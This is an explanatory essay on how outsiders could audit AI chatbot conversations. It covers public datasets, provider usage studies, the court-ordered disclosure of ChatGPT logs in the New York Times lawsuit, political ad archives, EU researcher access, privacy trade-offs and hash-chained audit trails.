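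A public dataset such as WildChat is the easiest record to check because anyone can download the same conversations and repeat the count. But WildChat's users were people who found its website and accepted its terms, and they probably included a larger share of programmers and AI enthusiasts than the general public does. The site also had no user accounts, so the models had no information from people's earlier conversations. A researcher could use WildChat to measure how often a model accepted a false premise in a real question, but not whether it treated two people differently because of their earlier conversations.

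Volunteers could help with audits by donating conversations from their own accounts, since ChatGPT lets users download their history. But they would decide what to leave out. A landlord who rejected a tenant because of something a chatbot told him, for example, has little reason to send that conversation to a university.

Donors also give away information about other people. In a study of WildChat, Niloofar Mireshghallah and colleagues found identifying details in 48% of translation requests and 16% of code-editing requests. A woman who pastes in a letter from her sister may be happy to share it with researchers, but her sister has not agreed to share it.

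### Studies by the providers

Providers have far larger samples and can study them without publishing anyone's words. Anthropic described its method, Clio, in December 2024. Anthropic's Claude model first summarises each conversation, leaving out identifying details. Software groups similar summaries, and Claude writes a title and description for each group. Anthropic discards groups that come from too few users, and Claude checks the rest for private information. An analyst can see, for example, that many people asked for help with a website, but not what any of them wrote.

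Anthropic applied Clio to a million conversations and found that web and mobile app development was the most common use, at about 10%. Clio recovered the mix of topics with 94% accuracy in a test on invented conversations whose topics Anthropic already knew.

OpenAI published a similar study, *How People Use ChatGPT*, in September 2025. Language models sorted messages from about a million conversations into categories. The share of messages unrelated to work rose from 53% to 73% in a year. In a court filing that December, OpenAI (2025) said it had removed identifying details before the messages were sorted, and that nobody on the research team was allowed to read them. The study left out users under 18, deleted conversations, and people who had refused to let the company train its models on their chats.

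In both studies, the company chose the sample and the questions, and outsiders could not repeat the analysis. OpenAI checked its classifiers against people's judgements of some messages from WildChat, a public dataset. This helps a little, but readers still have to trust that the classifiers worked as well on ChatGPT's private conversations.

The studies mainly measured what people use chatbots for, not whether the answers were accurate or fair. A provider could use the same methods to look for a slant. For example, it could use a model to check every answer about a state senate race and record which candidates' experience each answer mentioned. False accusations would be harder to detect, because a model cannot tell that an embezzlement claim is wrong if it lacks the facts of the case. Providers also have a reason not to publish a study that makes them look bad.

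### Twenty million conversations for a newspaper lawsuit

A court can order a provider to show outsiders its logs, even if the provider objects. The New York Times sued OpenAI and Microsoft in late 2023 over the use of its articles in AI, and other publishers later joined the litigation. The publishers wanted ChatGPT's logs partly to see how often it reproduced their work.

According to OpenAI, the publishers first proposed a sample of more than 1.4 billion conversations, then asked for 120 million, and finally agreed to 20 million. OpenAI gave them a list of conversations with basic details but no text, and they chose nearly 20 million from it. Anderson Kill's *Special Edition* (2025), a law firm's newsletter, describes the sample as consumer conversations from December 2022 to November 2024, excluding temporary, deleted and Enterprise chats.

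In October 2025 OpenAI offered to search the sample itself and hand over only the relevant conversations. It would use agreed search terms and look for runs of words that matched the publishers' articles. For the other conversations, it would provide categories assigned by software. The publishers wanted all 20 million conversations, with users' identifying details removed.

Magistrate Judge Ona Wang sided with the publishers in November. She considered even conversations without any copied text relevant, because OpenAI's defence depended partly on the many other things people do with ChatGPT. District Judge Sidney Stein upheld her orders on 5 January 2026. Data Privacy and Security Insider's *When Chats Become Evidence* (2026) explains that he did not believe the law required her to choose the least burdensome method. He was reviewing her decision rather than making it afresh, and found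 it "neither clearly erroneous nor contrary to law", according to ABA Journal's *ChatGPT creator must turn over 20M chat logs in copyright litigation*.

The publishers and their expert had estimated that between 0.001% and 0.006% of conversations were specifically relevant to their claims. In 20 million conversations, that would be between

20,000,000 × 0.00001 = 200

and

20,000,000 × 0.00006 = 1,200

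OpenAI cited these percentages to show how many irrelevant conversations it would have to disclose. But the full sample lets the publishers calculate their own rate and look for paraphrases that a search for matching words would miss. Data Privacy and Security Insider points out that when one side controls the search tools, the other may be unable to check whether the results are complete.

Ten days after Stein ruled, Wang called the volume of OpenAI's redactions "frankly mindboggling" and told the company to redo them quickly with a lighter touch (Whitford and Rubenfeld, *Volume of redactions in ChatGPT discovery logs 'mindboggling,' US judge says*, 2026). In March she ordered OpenAI to produce another 88 million logs (Bloomberg Law, *New York Times Wins Bid for OpenAI President's Diary in IP Suit*, 2026). These dated from before OpenAI introduced a filter to stop ChatGPT from repeating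 protected text. An auditor looking for any error that a company has since fixed would likewise need records from before the fix.

On 9 July the publishers asked the court to penalise OpenAI for hiding and destroying evidence. The New York Times' *NYT Motion for Sanctions v. OpenAI July 9 2026* (2026) alleges that OpenAI deleted or compressed billions of conversations, making them unsearchable. It also alleges that OpenAI replaced millions of the conversations the publishers had chosen and so skewed the sample. If that is true, the publishers never had full control over the selection.

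The publishers also say that an OpenAI employee's testimony contradicts what the company had told them about its ability to search its data (O'Brien and Noveck, 2026, *News outlets urge a judge to sanction OpenAI*). *OpenAI faces discovery sanctions motion by New York Times* (Chat GPT Is Eating the World, 2026) reproduces part of the motion, but the lawyers blacked out what the employee admitted. OpenAI rejects the accusations and says it was protecting its users (24matins, 2026, *La guerre du copyright entre la presse américain et OpenAI*). The court does not appear to have ruled on the motion by early December. At the start of November, the publishers were also still waiting to hear whether the judge would decide the copyright claims without a trial (Rijo, 2026, *OpenAI quotes 20 briefs, US government included, against New York Times*).

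Few people could pay for this kind of access. O'Brien and Noveck report that the New York Times has spent more than $28 million on its lawsuits against AI companies. The publishers' experts can examine the conversations, but a protective order restricts what they may do with them, so other researchers cannot check the experts' work.

A sample would also be of little use to someone like Robby Starbuck, who needs logs to show what Google's AI told other people about him. Suppose a provider stores 20 billion conversations, and 80 of them falsely call a particular man a murderer. The expected number of those in a random sample of 20 million is

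80 × 20,000,000 / 20,000,000,000 = 0.08

Even if the sample included one, the process that protects users' identities might have removed his name. He would need the provider to search all its records for him. OpenAI told the court that it compresses conversations for long-term storage and has to decompress them before it can search the text.

### What political advertising archives opened

Political advertising posed a similar problem. Before the 2016 US presidential election, a Russian organisation bought Facebook ads that it could aim at selected groups of users. A journalist outside those groups might never have seen them. Facebook opened a public archive of American political ads in May 2018, and Google published one that August.

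Facebook's archive shows the ad, the page that ran it, who paid for it, when it ran, and estimates of how much it cost and how many times people saw it. It also breaks down the audience by age, gender and region. A candidate can therefore find an ad attacking her that Facebook never showed her, and see roughly who saw it.

Researchers soon found gaps in the archive. Laura Edelson and colleagues at New York University calculated that between May 2018 and June 2019, advertisers spent at least $37 million on archived ads that did not disclose who had paid for them. Victor Le Pochat and colleagues later studied ads that Facebook had to classify itself because the advertisers had not declared them political. Facebook got 83% of those decisions wrong, either missing political ads or labelling ordinary ads as political. Two days before the UK election of December 2019, a fault also caused about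 74,000 political ads to disappear from the archive.

Facebook's public ad archive originally left out how advertisers had chosen their audiences. The New York University team collected some of that information from volunteers who installed a browser extension, but Facebook disabled the researchers' accounts in August 2021. By then, Facebook had offered approved researchers some targeting data from the 2020 US election. To protect privacy, it excluded ads with fewer than 100 views, a threshold that would exclude almost every private AI answer.

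An advertisement is much easier to publish than a conversation. The advertiser wrote it for other people to see, and it normally contains nothing about the person who saw it. One archived copy can also represent 50,000 viewings. In a chatbot conversation, the user writes half the text, and she may have mentioned private details such as her debts to get a useful answer. Even if an archive published only the chatbot's half, a reply advising her how to leave a violent husband would still reveal a great deal about her.

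There would also be too many conversations for people to read. By OpenAI's count, ChatGPT users were sending about 18 billion messages a week in July 2025. A public archive could instead hold the company's instructions to its model and the model's answers to test questions, neither of which would contain users' private information.

### Advertisements inside chatbots

Chatbots now carry advertising. OpenAI began testing ads in ChatGPT in the United States in February 2026, for adults on its free and cheapest paid plans. Under the policy it announced in January, ads are labeled, appear separately from the answer, and cannot appear near sensitive topics such as health or politics. Users can ask why they are seeing an ad. OpenAI also promised that advertisers would not influence the answers or receive users' conversations. Google marks the ads in its AI Overviews as sponsored.

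An ad's label shows that somebody paid for it, but only to people who see the ad. In the EU, the Digital Services Act requires the largest platforms and search engines to keep each ad in a public archive until a year after it last appears. The archive must show who paid for the ad, how many people saw it and the main criteria used to target them. Google Search is on the EU's list of these services, so the requirement covers ads that appear with its AI Overviews.

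Even a complete archive of this kind would not contain the answers that appeared next to the ads. If a mortgage company advertises beside answers about mortgages, an outsider can see that it paid for the ad, but not whether the answers became more favourable to the company afterwards. A tester could look for a change by asking the same questions before and after the campaign. To find out whether the payment caused the change, someone would need to see the contracts and the instructions given to the model.

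### The objection from privacy

People tell chatbots things they would not put in an email to a friend. OpenAI gave the court examples such as a letter to a partner, questions about immigration status and plans for a journalistic investigation. The users in the sample were not parties to the publishers' lawsuit and had no chance to object. OpenAI called the order one of the largest transfers of private personal information that an American district court had ever required.

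Removing names only partly protects these users. OpenAI said its software removes names, contact details and identifying numbers, but is not designed to remove other private information, such as a medical history or confidential computer code. Details that seem harmless on their own can also identify someone when combined. In 2006 the internet company AOL published the searches of 650,000 users without their names, and two New York Times reporters identified one of the users.

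The newspaper's own conduct supports the objection. It had resisted giving OpenAI its employees' conversations with an AI tool, saying it needed to protect journalists' sources. Wang had refused to make it hand them over. OpenAI asked why strangers' private conversations deserved less protection.

Tailored answers worsen the conflict between privacy and auditing, because an auditor can't tell whether a service changed an answer to suit a user's politics without knowing what it had stored about them. In *The Privacy Challenges of Emerging Personalized AI Services*, MacCarthy (2025) expects AI companies to compete for information about people's religion, health and sexual orientation as well as their tastes. He quotes OpenAI's Sam Altman describing an ideal model that could draw on every conversation, book and email in a person's life. Removing the user's profile from the records would protect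 her privacy but also remove the evidence of tailoring.

Inspection can do harm even if nobody leaks anything, because people may be afraid to ask questions that an official could read. Other people also appear in the conversations, including those users complain about and those whose messages they paste in.

Wang accepted that users' privacy concerns were sincere, but thought three safeguards were enough: the sample was a tiny fraction of the tens of billions of conversations OpenAI held, OpenAI's software had removed identifying details, and the protective order limited what the publishers could do with the text. These safeguards may be enough for one lawsuit in which a judge supervises a few experts. Giving the same access to every researcher who asked would be much harder to justify.

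### Aggregate figures

A provider could release totals without releasing the conversations themselves. For example, the share of answers about a candidate that left out their time on the school board would reveal a slant without showing who had asked. For common slants, this protects users' privacy and makes the audit only slightly less effective.

Publishing only the categories that include many users works poorly for rare errors. If a provider required at least 100 users per category, a false accusation of murder that 80 people had read would never appear. If the provider lowered the threshold to one, readers could learn from the published figures that somebody had asked about a particular man, and they might guess that it was his wife.

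Aggregate figures also depend on how the provider defines the categories. It could count only factual errors and report a low rate, even if many accurate answers favoured one candidate. A regulator could reduce that problem by setting the definitions before the provider looks at the data.

### Secure research rooms and EU access

Researchers who need to read the text could do so in a secure room, which is now usually a restricted computer system. They can analyse the records there but cannot copy them, and someone checks the results before they are released. Statistics offices have long given researchers access to tax and census records this way. OpenAI's usage study used a similar system to combine data on ChatGPT use with information about people's jobs, and the system released only figures covering at least 100 users.

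The EU's Digital Services Act could now require this kind of access. It lets approved researchers request unpublished data from the largest platforms and search engines, under detailed rules that took effect on 29 October 2025. Applicants must belong to a research organisation, be independent of commercial interests, disclose their funding, protect the data and publish their results free of charge. The regulator in the provider's home country makes the final decision on an application. For Google, that is Ireland's media regulator, which can require researchers to use a secure system.

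The researcher proposes the sample, and the regulator approves it. The provider can ask for changes within 15 days if it doesn't have the data or if access would seriously threaten security or trade secrets, but it must suggest an alternative. Another approved researcher could later check the findings by requesting the same records, if the provider still had them.

Researchers can use the procedure only to study risks to society, such as effects on elections, and only for services on the EU's list. A team could ask for a sample of AI Overviews about candidates, but a man whom an overview had called a murderer could not use the procedure to find out who had read it. The act also gives researchers easier access to public data, but this is of little use for studying private answers. In December 2025 the European Commission fined X €120 million, partly for obstructing researchers' access even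 to public data and partly for faults in its advertising archive.

MacCarthy suggested similar safeguards for a US government proposal to make Google share search records with competitors. He wanted Google to remove identifying details first, the recipients to promise not to identify the users, and the supervising committee to include a privacy expert. Such a promise should be easier to enforce against academics, who have less reason than a rival AI company to build profiles of the users.

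### Searches that the provider runs

An outside auditor could also write the queries and have the provider run them, so that nobody new reads the conversations. This is close to what OpenAI offered the publishers. For a search about a particular person, this method works better than a secure room, because the auditor could search for every answer that linked a name to a crime and receive only the wording of the accusations and the number of people who read them.

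The records a company gives to outside researchers can be incomplete, as happened with Facebook. It gave researchers a large set of figures about how users shared links, and several teams based studies on it. In 2021 Fabio Giglietto, a researcher in Italy, noticed that the figures did not match a report the company had published. Facebook admitted that it had left out about half of its US users. Giglietto could find the mistake only because he had the published report to compare with the figures.

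An auditor of a chatbot could create such a source herself. She could hold 100 test conversations from ordinary accounts, without telling the provider which ones they were, and then ask it to search its logs for the topics she had used. If the search returned only 70 of them, it would be missing about

(100 − 70) / 100 = 30%

of conversations like hers. This would cost little and expose nobody's private messages. It would not catch a provider that searched properly and then misreported the results for everyone else, so an inspector would still need the power to examine some original records.

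### Short retention

A company cannot leak or hand over a conversation it has already deleted. OpenAI normally deletes a chat from its systems within 30 days of the user deleting it, with exceptions for legal and security reasons. But in May 2025, as part of the lawsuit, Wang ordered OpenAI to keep conversations it would otherwise have deleted. That requirement ended for new conversations in late September.

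Short retention protects users better than the other options, but it also destroys evidence that someone else may need. Suppose an employer rejects a woman in January because of an AI's answer about her, and she learns this in June. If the provider keeps answers for only 30 days, the record will be gone. A provider could reduce the conflict by deleting most conversations quickly but saving those that name a person who has complained. That would preserve later answers about her, but not the answer that led to her rejection.

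### What an audit trail would record

Some useful records contain nothing that a user wrote. *Audit Trails for Accountability in Large Language Models* (Ojewale, Suresh and Venkatasubramanian, 2026) proposes a log of how a company builds, changes and runs an AI system. In its hypothetical example, a bank's chatbot recommends an unsuitable mortgage. Months later, investigators need to know which version was running, what instructions it had and who had approved them, but the answers are scattered across emails and technical files.

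The log would begin with the training data and its licences. For each later change, it would record the data used, the test results and the decision to release the new version. Once the system was in use, the log would also cover its instructions, its settings for choosing words, the sources it retrieves information from and its safety filters. Alongside these automatic records, people would enter their own decisions, such as approving a release, allowing an exception to a rule, or formally declaring that the company had completed a required check. Each entry would name the person responsible and give a reason.

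To make tampering visible, Ojewale and colleagues link the entries with hashes. A hash is a short code that software calculates from a text, and changing even a comma produces a different code. Each new hash also includes the previous one:

hash of entry 500 = SHA-256(entry 500 + hash of entry 499)

SHA-256 is a standard way to calculate this code, called a hash. If someone later changes entry 500, an auditor who recalculates the chain will find that the entry's hash no longer matches the recorded one.

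A company that controls the whole log could still alter entry 500 and recalculate every hash after it. Ojewale and colleagues therefore suggest adding digital signatures or storing hashes with an outside service. If a provider sent a regulator its latest hash every evening, the regulator could detect any later change to that day's entries. But the hashes can't reveal an event that the company never recorded.

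Ojewale and colleagues built a small prototype to show that developers could easily add such a log to existing software. They did not test it in a company with millions of users, and they acknowledge that a busy service could produce millions of records. They also stress that a log shows the order of events but not whether one event caused another.

For consumer chatbots, the record of changes to the system would be the easiest part to adopt. When Grok began bringing up "white genocide" in unrelated conversations, xAI blamed an unauthorised change to the chatbot's instructions. With an audit trail, an investigator could have seen what was changed, when, and from whose account, without reading anyone's conversations.

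The working version also stores hashes of individual questions and replies, which could confirm that a user's copy of an answer is genuine even if the provider has deleted the text. If one of the mothers who read about Starbuck had saved the exact wording, Google could calculate its hash and look for a match. Starbuck could not use the hashes to find other readers, because a hash cannot be searched for a name.
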